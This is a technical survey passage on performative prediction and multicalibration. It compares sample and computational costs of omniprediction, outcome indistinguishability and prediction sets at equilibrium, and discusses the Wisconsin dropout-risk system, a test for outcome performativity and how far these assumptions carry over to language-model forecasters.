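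OI needs fewer samples than multicalibration for a given finite collection of tests. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* shows that about ln(k)/ε² samples are enough for k tests. The same bound explains why multicalibration needs more. Multicalibration error adds up the size of the bias at every forecast value, and capturing that sum requires a test for every way of assigning a plus or minus sign to the values. With about 1/ε values, there are 2^(1/ε) such tests for each group. The logarithm of this number is about 1/ε, which raises the sample requirement from 1/ε² to 1/ε³.

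Perdomo's definition of performative multicalibration uses a chosen list of tests and limits the error on each one separately. This makes it closer to OI with finitely many tests, despite its name, so its 1/ε² rate doesn't contradict the 1/ε³ lower bound.

Omniprediction also takes only about 1/ε² samples. A user with two possible actions needs to know only whether the forecast is above or below a threshold, so a short list of threshold tests can replace the full set of sign patterns. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that for proper losses, the error can shrink in proportion to √(V/n), where V measures the complexity of the comparison class and n is the number of samples. Up to logarithmic factors, this is the best possible rate even for minimizing just the proportion of wrong yes-or-no answers. So when forecasts don't affect outcomes,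 training a predictor for every proper loss takes about as much data as training a model for one.

The restriction to a comparison class is essential. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that competing with every possible predictor is comparable to learning the true probabilities, and the amount of data needed for that can grow exponentially with the number of features.

They also show that calibrated multiaccuracy, the older route to omniprediction, takes at least 1/ε^(5/2) samples with a deterministic predictor, which is more than omniprediction itself needs. The extra samples are needed because its two requirements conflict. Checking calibration requires many cases with the same forecast, so the predictor should use few distinct values, but multiaccuracy may require forecasts that vary with the features. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, found the exact rates for moderately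 large collections of groups, which are about 1/ε^(5/2) for randomized predictors and 1/ε^(8/3) for deterministic ones. With ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, omniprediction takes 10,000 samples, calibrated multiaccuracy takes 100,000 with a randomized predictor or about 215,000 with a deterministic one, and multicalibration takes a million.

### Deterministic forecasts and responses that jump

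Okoroafor and colleagues (2025) had already reached the 1/ε² rate for omniprediction with many kinds of loss, but their predictors were randomized, so two people with identical features could receive different forecasts. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* gives deterministic predictors for OI, omniprediction and multicalibration, and increases the amount of data needed by at most logarithmic factors.

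The simplest way to make a randomized predictor deterministic is to make its random choices once, in advance, and keep them. This works if few people share the same features, because the individual errors average out, but it can fail when many do. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of people, and the outcome never occurs for the first and always occurs for the second. A predictor gives the first kind a forecast of 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second kind. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but if each kind always receives the same one of these two forecasts, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

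The new algorithm solves this by estimating the true probability for common kinds of people from repeated records. It then allows only forecasts close to that estimate, and the more common a kind is, the narrower the permitted range. The coin tosses that matter most can therefore change the forecast only slightly.

This step fails when people react to forecasts, because there is no longer a single probability to estimate. In the intensive care example, if a doctor published the 90% mortality rate learned from past records, the forecast would trigger the extra care and become false. For patients with identical features, any single forecast is wrong by at least 20 percentage points, however many records the hospital has. If the response is continuous, a correct forecast exists, but the proof still doesn't apply, because the probability being estimated changes with the forecast.

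The new methods don't appear to remove the 1/ε⁴ term from performative omniprediction, because performative decision OI doesn't fit the theorem. Each test in the theorem uses one forecast, whereas the recommended decision depends on the model's probabilities for all the decisions. Performative OI does reduce to a finite list of ordinary tests on static data if the data come from a randomized experiment and the assigned decision is treated as another feature. This comparison is inferred from the definitions, and it doesn't rule out a better bound by another method.

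### Guarantees at equilibrium

Perdomo's bound holds however strongly people react. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) prove an apparently opposite result in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*. They study prediction sets, which list the outcomes a forecaster considers plausible and must contain the actual outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. A set that lists every possible outcome always meets this requirement but is uninformative.

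Mahrous and Di Pietro require the sets to be valid at equilibrium, that is, on the data that a performatively stable predictor would cause. They measure the strength of feedback by a number L, such that changing the predictor by a distance d changes the probability of any event by at most L · d. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee valid and informative sets in every such environment, whatever the sample size. If L is below 1, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so it is 4 times the amount needed without feedback at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9.

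To see where this factor comes from, suppose an event happens with probability a + Lp after a forecast of p. The fixed point is a/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, it is 50% if a is 0.05 and 60% if a is 0.06. An error of one percentage point in a becomes an error of ten points in the fixed point, so the forecaster has to estimate a ten times as precisely, which takes 100 times as much data.

The factor of 100 is a lower bound on the worst case. Mahrous and Di Pietro match it with an algorithm that averages the later rounds of retraining, but only when the loss is smooth and strongly convex. Their more general algorithm has a factor of 1/(1 − L)³, or 1,000 at L = 0.9. In simulations with L up to 0.7, the number of samples needed to get within two percentage points of the target closely followed 107/(1 − L)² + 97, which is about 200 at L = 0 and 1,290 at L = 0.7. This increase is about sixfold, while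 1/(1 − L)² alone increases elevenfold, because the constant term of 97 doesn't depend on feedback.

The proof of impossibility also shows why it does not contradict Perdomo's result. Consider two possible worlds with L = 1 and a tiny number η. In the first, after a forecast of p, the event happens with probability p + η, capped at 1 − η. In the second, the probability is p − η, but never below η. The only fixed point is 1 − η in the first world and η in the second, so at equilibrium the event is almost certain in the first and almost impossible in the second. If η is small enough compared with 1/n, n observations cannot reliably distinguish the two worlds. An informative prediction set must contain a single outcome, and that outcome will be wrong in one of the worlds.

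Now suppose the forecaster publishes 50%. The event happens with probability 0.5 + η or 0.5 − η, so the forecast is off by only η in both worlds. It passes every test with values between −1 and 1 to within η, and the forecaster doesn't need to know which world it is in. Perdomo requires forecasts to match the outcomes they cause, while Mahrous and Di Pietro require validity at an exact equilibrium, which may be far from the forecast.

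The forecast of 50% is also almost stable, since no rival can reduce the squared loss on the resulting outcomes by more than η². So a forecast can be nearly stable in terms of loss without being near a stable point. Someone who only wants the current forecasts to be reliable doesn't need the stronger guarantee. The first step of Mahrous and Di Pietro's proof shows that fresh data from a deployed predictor give valid prediction sets for that predictor, and it places no limit on L. The stronger guarantee matters to an organization that will keep retraining and wants to know in advance how reliable its prediction sets will be once the model has settled.

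### The rates compared

The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors. N is the number of decisions, and k is the number of tests.

| Guarantee | Setting | Samples for error ε | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performative OI | Randomized decisions | N² · ln(\|H\|\|L\|)/ε² | Kim and Perdomo |
| Performative decision OI | New randomized decisions in each round | N³/ε⁴ | Kim and Perdomo |
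| Performative multicalibration with K29 | Live publication, continuous tests, any response | k/ε² | Perdomo |
| OI | Static data, deterministic predictor | ln(k)/ε² | *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* |
| Omniprediction for proper losses | Static data, deterministic predictor | V/ε² | Gibbs and Tibshirani |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Static data | 1/ε^(5/2) randomized, 1/ε^(8/3) deterministic | Lu and colleagues |
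| Multicalibration | Static data, number of groups grows as ε shrinks | 1/ε³ | *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* |
| Valid prediction sets at equilibrium | Repeated deployment, L below 1 | 1/((1 − L)²ε²) | Mahrous and Di Pietro |

Depending on the row, the error ε can be an excess loss, a bias on one test, a total bias over all forecast values or a shortfall in coverage, so a lower rate doesn't always mean a better method.

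The guarantees for the two performative approaches have one advantage over those for ordinary retraining. The errors in the first three rows shrink to zero as the sample grows, even if everyone reacts, because the data already include people's reactions to the decisions or forecasts, whereas the limit that Rodemann and colleagues proved for retraining stays above zero if a fixed share of people react. But this advantage depends on recorded features staying the same, which Rodemann and colleagues don't assume.

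## What the guarantees cost in computation

Even with enough records, learning from them can take too long. In the earlier example with a million rules, ten losses and 143,000 records, checking every pair of rule and loss in turn would take more than a trillion steps, and POI-Boost may have to repeat the check up to 300 times. A million rules is also a fairly small class. There are more than 10¹⁷ decision trees that ask three yes-or-no questions in a row, chosen from a list of 100, and then assign one of three kinds of support.

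A designer has to find a test that the current predictor fails, correct the predictor, and later run the finished predictor on new people. Finding the failed test usually takes the most computation. Each correction takes little, but corrections accumulate and can make the finished predictor slow.

### Auditing as classification

Kim and Perdomo turn the audit into a cost-sensitive classification problem so that they don't have to check rules one by one. Each example has features and a cost for every class, where the classes are the available decisions. A program called a learner looks for a rule whose choices have a low average cost.

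To build the examples, take each record (x, ŷ, y) from the randomized experiment and draw a modeled outcome ỹ, which is 1 with probability p̃(x, ŷ). The cost of decision ŷ is ℓ(x, ŷ, ỹ) − ℓ(x, ŷ, y), the modeled loss minus the real one, and every other decision costs nothing. A rule h agrees with the random assignment for about one person in N, where N is the number of decisions, so

average cost of h = [M(h) − R(h)]/N,

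where M(h) and R(h) are again the rule's modeled and real losses. If the model underestimates the loss of some rule, that rule has a negative average cost, and the learner can find it. Reversing the sign of every cost and running the learner again finds rules whose loss the model overestimates. Auditing the comparison class therefore takes two calls to the learner for each loss, or 2|L| in each round.

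In the tutoring example, the initial model gives every student a 50% chance of graduating, so its average loss under 1 − y is 0.5. A student's assigned kind of tutoring then has an average cost of 0.5 if the student graduated and −0.5 if not. Suppose 500 of 1,000 students get the unsuitable kind, and 200 of them graduate. The rule that gives everyone the unsuitable kind has a total cost of 200 · 0.5 − 300 · 0.5 = −50, or −0.05 per student. Multiplying by N = 2 gives −0.1, which is the modeled loss of 0.5 minus the real loss of 0.6. With the signs reversed, the learner would find the rule that gives everyone suitable tutoring.

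If some rule has an average cost of −ρ or lower, the learner only has to return a rule with an average cost of −ρ/2 or lower, which need not be the worst violation. The violations it finds may then be half as large, which could quadruple the number of rounds, because the progress from each correction depends on the square of the violation.

The model's own recommendations consist of one rule for each loss, so the designer can check these |L| rules directly, without a search. With three decisions, ten losses and 300 rounds, the whole procedure takes up to 6,000 calls to an exact learner and 3,000 direct checks.

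Both numbers grow in proportion to the number of losses. The data requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of losses, so a designer with a thousand losses might have enough records but not enough time. Preparing for changes in the population takes more computation, because each weighting of the population adds a new version of every loss. With 50 weightings, each round needs 50 times as many calls, and large weights also increase the number of rounds.

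Performative multiaccuracy is a partial shortcut for losses that depend only on the decision and the outcome. It covers all of these losses at once for the rules in the comparison class. Auditing it takes 2N calls per round, or six calls with three decisions, however many losses there are.

### What "efficient" means here

Kim and Perdomo acknowledge that cost-sensitive classification is hard in the worst case, although software often solves it well in practice. Even with two decisions, it includes the problem of finding the linear boundary that makes the fewest mistakes on noisy data. This problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm to solve every case in time polynomial in the number of features. The claim that POI-Boost is efficient therefore assumes access to a working learner for cost-sensitive classification.

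If the learner misses a violation, POI-Boost may stop too early, and its output wouldn't show the mistake. The part of the guarantee that rests on the direct checks would still hold, because those checks don't use the learner. A school district could still trust the modeled loss of each recommended rule, but it could no longer be confident that no rule in the comparison class does much better.

Finding the best rule in a class for a single loss can be just as hard as omniprediction. Practitioners usually avoid the difficulty by minimizing a convex loss over a simple family of models. This is fast, but it can miss the effect of the decision entirely, as the logistic regression in the tutoring example did.

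### Keeping the finished model small

To get the model's probabilities for a new student, a program starts at ½ and replays the corrections in order. Some corrections came from rules in the comparison class, and replaying these only requires evaluating the rules. Others came from the model's recommendations at the time, which depended on its probabilities for all N decisions.

If the program computes each of these probabilities separately, each may require N more from the previous round, and so on back to the start. After t rounds, the work can grow as N^t. With N = 3 decisions, this is about 3.5 billion evaluations after 20 rounds and more than 10¹⁴³ after 300.

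Kim and Perdomo solve this by computing the probabilities for all the decisions together. The program starts with a list of N entries, each equal to ½. For each correction, it works out which decision the student would have received, using the current list if necessary, and changes only that entry. Three hundred corrections then take 300 short steps. The model's size grows linearly with the number of rounds and polynomially with N and the size of the programs for the rules and losses, but it doesn't depend on how complicated the true response map is.

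### Why calibration does not carry over cheaply

In ordinary prediction, multicalibration removes the need to list the losses and only requires checking the cases at each forecast value. When decisions affect outcomes, the best decision depends on N probabilities, one for each possible decision, so directly extending calibration would require checking every combination of these probabilities separately. If each probability can take 20 values, three decisions give 20³ = 8,000 combinations, and ten give about 10¹³, more than a thousand for every person alive. Most of these combinations would be empty in any data set, and the rest would usually contain too few people for a reliable check.

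Decision calibration avoids this by grouping people only by the decision the model recommends, so there are N groups to check for any one loss. Kim and Perdomo adapt it from work on outcomes with many categories.

The remaining difficulty is to find a loss for which the condition fails. A loss depends only on the decision and the outcome, so with N decisions and two outcomes it consists of 2N numbers. Trying 20 values for each number means testing 64 million losses with three decisions and about 10²⁶ with ten. Correcting a violation is easy once it is found, because the model only needs to store those 2N numbers and the decision concerned. A compact model that works for all these losses therefore exists, but Kim and Perdomo leave open how to find it without a search that may be exponential in N.

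### When tests can query the predictor

Saving one list of probabilities works because each test uses the model's probabilities for only one person. An auditor with oracle access can also run the predictor on other people, which greatly changes the amount of computation required.

Let s be the size of the tests. Dwork and colleagues show that when the tests have no access or sample access to the predictor, some predictor of size proportional to s/ε² always passes them. If each test can make q queries to the predictor, their construction has size s · q^(O(1/ε²)), where the O hides a constant factor. As in the naive version of POI-Boost, the size grows this way because each correction contains a test and each test runs the previous predictor q times. A single saved list is not enough to avoid these runs, since the queries may concern different people.

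They also prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable if counting cliques is as hard as it appears. A clique is a set of points in a network, all linked to one another. The proof assumes that counting cliques of k points among n points takes at least about n^(αk) steps, for some constant α above zero. Under that assumption, there are tests on networks of d points that take roughly d³ steps and d queries each, but no predictor that takes far fewer than d^(αk) steps can pass them all with ε = 1/(100k). As the permitted error ε shrinks, k grows and the predictor must become far slower, while each test still takes roughly d³ steps.

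In the proof, the outcomes encode the answers to a series of increasingly hard problems. Each test checks the predictor's answers to one problem by querying it about the easier problem before it. A predictor that passes all the tests must be able to solve the hardest problem, even though no test has to solve a hard problem alone.

Dwork and colleagues prove a related result for smaller errors under the weaker assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE, which means roughly that some problems solvable with modest memory have no fast randomized algorithm. They show that there are polynomial-time tests that no polynomial-time predictor can pass. Both results also hold when the auditor has the predictor's code, since the auditor can then run any query.

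These lower bounds don't apply to the two performative guarantees, because their tests don't query the predictor about other people. But if auditors can query risk scores, as Dwork and colleagues recommend, they may find faults that no fast predictor could avoid.

### Computing forecasts for publication

Performative multicalibration requires no search over decision rules, and it takes little computation when the list of tests is short. According to Perdomo, K29 takes about t · k steps to make its t-th forecast with k tests, up to logarithmic factors, so n forecasts take about n²k steps. For linear tests on d features, d replaces k. The factor t arises because K29 compares each new person with all the earlier ones.

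With a finite list of k tests, K29 can keep the running totals described earlier instead of making these comparisons. Each forecast then takes about k steps for every halving of the interval, and 20 halvings locate the forecast to within a millionth. For 100 tests and 177,000 forecasts, this reduces the work from about 31 trillion steps to about 350 million. A simple gradient method for minimizing squared loss with 100 coefficients takes on the order of 100 steps per case, so K29 takes perhaps 20 times as many steps.

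The finished predictor chooses one of its n past rules at random for each person, so the forecaster must be able to reconstruct all of them. Saving the k totals from every round means storing about 18 million numbers in this example, which fit easily in a computer's memory. A new forecast then takes about 2,000 steps. Without the totals, the forecaster would have to keep all the past cases and compare each new person with up to 177,000 of them.

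### One recipe for many algorithms

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, show that K29 is one example of a general recipe. In each round, a no-regret learner chooses a test h, usually a weighted combination of the tests in the collection, with more weight on those that have exposed errors. The forecaster then looks for a distribution over forecasts p such that

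average of h(x, p) · (y − p) ≤ ε for every possible outcome y.

This condition is an expected variational inequality. In the betting game, the learner plays Skeptic, and the forecaster looks for forecasts that limit Skeptic's average winnings to ε. The learner therefore wins almost nothing, and no fixed test can do much better than the learner did. So the total error on any test is at most the learner's regret plus the sum of the permitted errors ε.

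Farina and Perdomo also prove that the second step is unavoidable. One can solve such an inequality with any efficient multicalibrated forecaster by showing it the same person repeatedly, choosing the worst outcome each time, and averaging the distributions it outputs.

The recipe makes some existing algorithms much faster. One of them took about t² steps to solve the inequality in round t, so T rounds took at least on the order of T³ steps. A newer solver's running time grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. Using it reduces the total to about T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors and the time needed to evaluate the tests.

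Using Hedge as the learner also reduces the data needed. Hedge is a standard method that adjusts the weight of each test multiplicatively, and its total error grows as √(T ln k) instead of K29's √(Tk). If the tests are continuous and the outcome is a single number, the forecaster can still publish one forecast at a time, so Perdomo's conversion should apply. By its standard bound, Hedge would then need about 136,000 forecasts to reach an error of 0.05 with 10,000 tests, compared with 5.2 million for K29.

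The recipe also allows outcomes to arrive late, which matters for graduation forecasts. Farina and Perdomo give a bound that grows with the square root of T + D, where D is the sum of all the delays. If a school system issues 60,000 forecasts a year and waits four years for each outcome, every outcome arrives 240,000 forecasts late. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing an error of 0.05 would then take about 96 million forecasts, or 1,600 years. The bound allows for an adversary, so real performance could be much better, but the guarantee itself is of little use to a school.

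For tests with jumps, or several outcomes at once, the solver generally returns a random mix of forecasts. The guarantee then requires that the outcome not depend on which forecast is drawn, though it may depend on the mix. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) states this condition explicitly for a related algorithm, which solves a linear program with two constraints for each forecast. People who read a published forecast react to the one that was drawn, so the fast methods for these cases don't carry over directly to performative forecasts.

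### When measuring the error is harder than learning

If there are too many groups to list, a designer needs a learner here too. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies static data and a learner for empirical risk minimization (ERM), which takes a list of weighted cases and returns the group function that fits them best. Let d be the VC dimension of the groups, which measures how many patterns they can describe. Up to logarithmic factors, the paper's algorithm uses d/ε³ samples and calls the learner d/ε⁶ times. Earlier algorithms of this kind needed at least 1/ε⁷ samples.

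For comparison, minimizing the rate of wrong yes-or-no answers takes one call on about d/ε² samples. If d = 10 and ε = 0.1, and we ignore constants and logarithms, it takes one call on 1,000 samples, while multicalibration takes ten million calls and 10,000 samples. Multicalibration may therefore be impractical even though it runs in polynomial time.

Using a learner instead of listing the groups can also require more data. An algorithm that lists the groups needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε² samples. Okoroafor proves that when d is at least about 1/ε and at most polynomial in 1/ε, any algorithm that accesses the groups only through polynomially many calls to a learner needs about d/ε³. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 100,000 samples instead of 11,000.

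Surprisingly, it can be hard for a regulator to check somebody else's predictor even when ERM is fast. Ordinary multicalibration error adds up the size of one group's bias at every forecast value, so an exact search has to try every pattern of signs. With 20 forecast values, this takes 2²⁰ (about a million) calls to ERM. Okoroafor proves that for some groups, even approximating this error to within a small constant factor is NP-hard, although ERM runs in linear time.

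Yet a designer can learn a predictor with low error for the same groups, because the learning algorithm controls the error as it builds the predictor and never has to measure the error of an arbitrary predictor.

The regulator could instead measure swap multicalibration error, which allows a different group at each forecast value. The search then splits into a separate problem for each value, so 40 calls are enough for 20 values. Swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low figure is good evidence that the ordinary error is also low, but a high figure doesn't prove that the ordinary error is high. Designers can also train a predictor to keep swap error low. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this online with two learners for each forecast value, one for each direction of error.

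The hardness result doesn't affect audits of a performative omnipredictor. Each of Kim and Perdomo's conditions concerns a single average, so two calls per loss cover both signs.

It is less clear whether an ERM learner is enough for performative multicalibration. Okoroafor cites a 2016 theorem by Hazan and Koren that, against a full adversary, any method with an optimization oracle needs time roughly at least the square root of the number of rules to achieve vanishing regret. Okoroafor's algorithm avoids this limit partly by assuming that people are drawn independently from a fixed population. Outcome performativity makes the same assumption, and only outcomes depend on the forecasts, so a similar method might work with continuous tests. However, Okoroafor doesn't consider outcomes that depend on forecasts.

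### The price of serving many losses

When there is only one loss, a learner also speeds up the direct search of the comparison class. The district sets the penalty for each assigned decision to the real loss ℓ(x, ŷ, y) and the penalty for every other decision to zero. A rule's average penalty is then its performative risk divided by N, so a single call to a learner that finds the rule with the lowest average penalty gives a nearly optimal rule.

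| Three decisions, ten losses, 300 rounds | Separate search for each loss | Performative omnipredictor |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an exact learner | 10 | Up to 6,000 |
| Direct checks of recommended rules | None | Up to 3,000 |
| Work for each new person | One rule | Up to 300 corrections, then a choice among three decisions |

For ten known losses, separate searches take far less computation than building an omnipredictor. But they require a learner that finds nearly the best rule, while the omnipredictor's audits can use a learner that finds violations half as large as the worst.

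The balance can change when many schools with different goals share one model, because a school using the finished model doesn't need a learner. For each student, the school only has to replay the corrections and evaluate its chosen loss six times, once for each combination of decision and outcome.

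## Where the assumptions hold and where they fail

Kim and Perdomo's paper on performative omniprediction and Perdomo's on performative multicalibration prove their indistinguishability guarantees but contain no experiments, so whether to use either method depends on how well its assumptions fit the problem. Data for checking the fit are scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of nobody who has recorded how a real population responds to a series of different models. Such a record would cover only deployed models, and collecting it could be expensive or unethical.

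### People who change their features

Both guarantees assume that people's recorded features don't change in response to the predictor. This assumption is safe for a date of birth or an old test score, but not for features that people can easily change. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success.

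A randomized experiment does not reveal this problem, because it assigns decisions without regard to features, so nobody gains by changing them. Suppose a bank lends at random and finds that applicants with a year of on-time payments repay 90% of the time and all others 50%. It then announces that it will lend only to the first group. If the groups are equally large, and half of the second group arranges a year of on-time payments without becoming more likely to repay, only about 77% of the applicants who now qualify will repay. Kim and Perdomo's protection against outside changes in the population doesn't help, because the bank's own rule caused this change.

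Even in the school example, the assumption is plausible for any single forecast but not for the whole series. Wisconsin scored students every year from fifth to eighth grade, using absences among other features. A warning in sixth grade might lead to help that improves attendance, which then enters the seventh-grade forecast.

### Outcomes that depend on other people

The response map also assumes that a person's outcome depends only on their own features and the decision made about them. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in real schools, because a tutor who helps one student has less time for another.

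Traffic violates this assumption more severely, because each driver's travel time depends on the routes other drivers take. Suppose a main road always takes 25 minutes, and a side road takes 10 minutes plus 20 times the share of drivers who use it. If an experiment sends half of the drivers down each road, the side road takes 20 minutes. Using a model fitted to this data to choose routes would send everyone down the side road, which would then take 30 minutes. More randomized data would not reveal the mistake, because each new experiment would split the drivers in the same way.

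Epidemics and bank runs have the same structure. A vaccine also protects the neighbors of the person who receives it, and a depositor's loss depends on whether other depositors withdraw. Choosing a larger unit can sometimes restore the assumption. The earlier banking examples treat the whole bank as one case, which is reasonable unless one bank's failure spreads to others. But larger units mean fewer cases, and a regulator with 50 banks cannot collect the tens of thousands of records that the bounds require.

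### A response that stays the same

People may need time to adapt to a new model. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect traffic to settle within hours of a change in route recommendations, but think loan applicants may take years to learn what a credit model rewards. Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe an extension called stateful performative prediction, in which the new data depend on both the deployed model and the previous data. In that setting, a response map estimated in the first month would soon be out of date.

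When the decision is a published forecast, the experiment itself may change how people respond. Forecasts drawn at random carry no information, so readers who notice this have good reason to ignore them. The experiment would then show little effect, even though people might react strongly to forecasts they trusted. Assigning tutors at random doesn't create this problem, because tutoring can help students however the school chose them.

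The decision must also involve the same treatment in the experiment and in later use. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former Milwaukee student objects to the "high risk" category because "you're already labeling them". This is an opinion and not a measured effect, but if a label discourages students, tutoring that comes with one may work less well than tutoring did in an experiment without one.

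### Decisions that nobody can try at random

Performative omniprediction needs a short list of decisions and a way to assign them at random. A school choosing among three kinds of support can do this. It is much harder for a national election forecaster, who gets only one observation per election because every voter can see the forecast. By Hoeffding's inequality, even comparing three possible forecasts to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take about 2,150 elections. The forecaster could randomize across local races instead, but would have to publish forecasts they believed to be false.

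There can also be too many possible decisions. In the earlier example with a million rules and ten losses, Kim and Perdomo's bound was 143,000 people for three decisions. If the decision is a forecast in whole percentage points, there are 101 possibilities and the bound rises to about 160 million. A language model that writes 100-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers, so no experiment could try more than a negligible fraction of them. Perdomo's method avoids this problem because it learns only from the forecasts it publishes.

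### What happened in Wisconsin

The best evidence about a deployed system comes from the Wisconsin study by Perdomo and colleagues, which covered about 215,000 students in four cohorts. The students received scores in eighth grade, and their graduation results were available by 2021.

The system ranked students fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of students in the low-risk category graduated on time, compared with 83% in the moderate-risk category and fewer than 70% in the high-risk category. But the scores consistently understated the chance of graduation, and by different amounts for different groups. White students with scores of around 35% and non-White students with scores close to 60% both graduated about 80% of the time. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore reach White students before non-White students with the same risk. Multicalibration would rule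 out this kind of error.

The scores may have been accurate until the schools' help made them wrong. Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the categories using a regression discontinuity design, the cutoff method described earlier. The system added a margin of about three percentage points to each score and labeled a student high risk if the result was below 78.5%. They compared students whose results were within one point of that cutoff.

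| Change of category | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

Both estimates suggest that warnings helped, but both are also consistent with no effect. The analysis included only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year, so schools that never looked at the scores don't fully explain the uncertainty. The estimates apply only near the cutoffs, but even 11.6 points is far less than the 45-point gap between a score of 35% and a graduation rate of 80%, so most of that gap was probably ordinary prediction error.

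Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools need individual scores to decide whom to help. Using data on about 160,000 students, they trained one model on all available features and another only on features of the school and district, then tested both on another 40,000 students. Of the 11% of students rated most at risk by the full model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those rated most at risk by the simpler one. If help adds five percentage points to the chances of anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, both groups would benefit equally. The simpler model's main drawback is that it misses struggling students in good schools.

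This argument assumes that everyone who could benefit would benefit about equally, in which case a response model would not help choose among them either. If some students gain much more than others, a response model could be valuable. Perdomo and colleagues found no clear differences between groups, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out large ones. Wisconsin's records also lack systematic data on the help students received, so no one could have trained a performative omnipredictor on them.

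### Testing for outcome performativity

A randomized trial of the labels would have given a clearer answer. *Actions Have Consequences* turns this idea into a general test called OPAB, which a designer can run before training a model. The designer assigns each person one of two predictions by coin toss, then uses a chi-squared test to check whether outcome rates differ between the two groups. The assignment must be random because a good model gives different predictions to people whose outcomes would have differed anyway.

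Let α₀ and α₁ be the outcome rates after the two predictions, and let s be their sum. At the usual 5% significance level, the paper estimates the number of people needed in each group as

N = 3.84 · s(2 − s)/(2(α₀ − α₁)²).

Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% requires about 190 people per group, and detecting a difference between 50% and 51% requires about 19,200. The same calculation gives the bounds for two more detailed models of the response. The paper calls effects too small to detect with the available sample "regions of indistinguishability" (a different idea from outcome indistinguishability).

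The formula underestimates the sample needed to detect an effect reliably. It gives the size at which the average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires roughly twice as many people, or about 1,250 students per group for an increase in graduation from 70% to 75%. Wisconsin labeled about 7,000 students in each grade high risk every year, so a trial of this size was feasible, though the state would have had to withhold the label from some students who seemed to need help.

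The paper tested OPAB on six ordinary data sets with artificial responses added. OPAB usually found strong effects and missed weak ones, as the formula predicts. The paper also tested OPAB on real data from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, which had placed recommended items at random positions on its page. The test treated left and right positions as the two "predictions" and a click as the outcome. OPAB found an effect in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was tiny, and OPAB detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records from the men's data. A page position is also not a forecast, although it would count as a decision in Kim and Perdomo's setting.

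A more basic limitation of OPAB is that it compares only overall averages. In Kim and Perdomo's tutoring example, both kinds of tutoring lead to the same overall graduation rate, even though the choice between them matters for every student. OPAB would therefore find no effect, however large the sample. The paper acknowledges that a negative result doesn't rule out performativity if responses vary with people's features. An audit for performative OI would find the effect in the same records if the comparison class included the rule that gives each student the kind of tutoring that suits them.

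### Forecasts on a changing network

Some of these assumptions are necessary only for a predictor that is trained once and then reused. While K29 is still running, its guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses each person's features and outcome.

| Assumption | Performative omnipredictor | Saved multicalibrated predictor | Online algorithm while it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features don't react | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
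| People don't affect one another | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| The response stays the same | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Decisions are few and assigned at random | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

*From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) uses this freedom to forecast links in a professional network such as LinkedIn. At each step, the platform estimates the probability that two people will be connected at the next step, then observes whether they are. A high forecast may lead it to recommend the connection. Each new link changes the contacts that later forecasts use as features, so there is no fixed population to sample from.

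Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Any Kernel, extends a variant of K29. After T forecasts, its average error on each test is at most proportional to 1/√T. The tests can involve pairs of demographic groups, the number of contacts two people share or the shape of the network around them. For discontinuous tests, the algorithm chooses at random between two almost equal forecasts, and the outcome must not depend on that choice. Dwork and colleagues consider this restriction negligible, but if the platform recommends connections only above a cutoff that lies between the two forecasts, the random choice determines whether the recommendation appears and so can affect the outcome.

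Dwork and colleagues also obtain an online form of omniprediction, but note that it gives a kind of performative stability, not optimality. Suppose a platform wants to encourage links between groups and uses the loss 1 − y, which is lower when a link forms. The guarantee compares rules using only the links that actually formed, so every rule has the same loss and the guarantee is trivially true. The platform would learn nothing from it about which recommendations work.

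### General-purpose AI predictors

Every assumption in the table is harder to justify for a language model that gives probabilities for any question. People can reword a question, or publish misleading web pages, to get the forecast they want. Thousands of users may read the same forecast about one bank, and their reactions combine. Their trust in the model will change as its record grows. They also read its explanations, so the outcome depends on more than the published probability.

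Performative omniprediction would apply only if a developer restricted the system to a few actions, such as three kinds of reminder, and tried them at random on people who don't affect one another. This might work for a particular product, but the system would no longer be general-purpose in that use.

Performative multicalibration looks more promising. A developer could treat the model's own probability as a feature and use K29 to compute the probability to publish. This would require questions with clear yes-or-no answers, tests that vary smoothly with the forecast, and answers that arrive before the next forecast. With 100 tests, 40,000 resolved questions would bring the average error on each test within 0.05. The guarantee doesn't depend on how users respond or how the model works internally, so it would still hold for a far more capable model as long as K29 keeps running.

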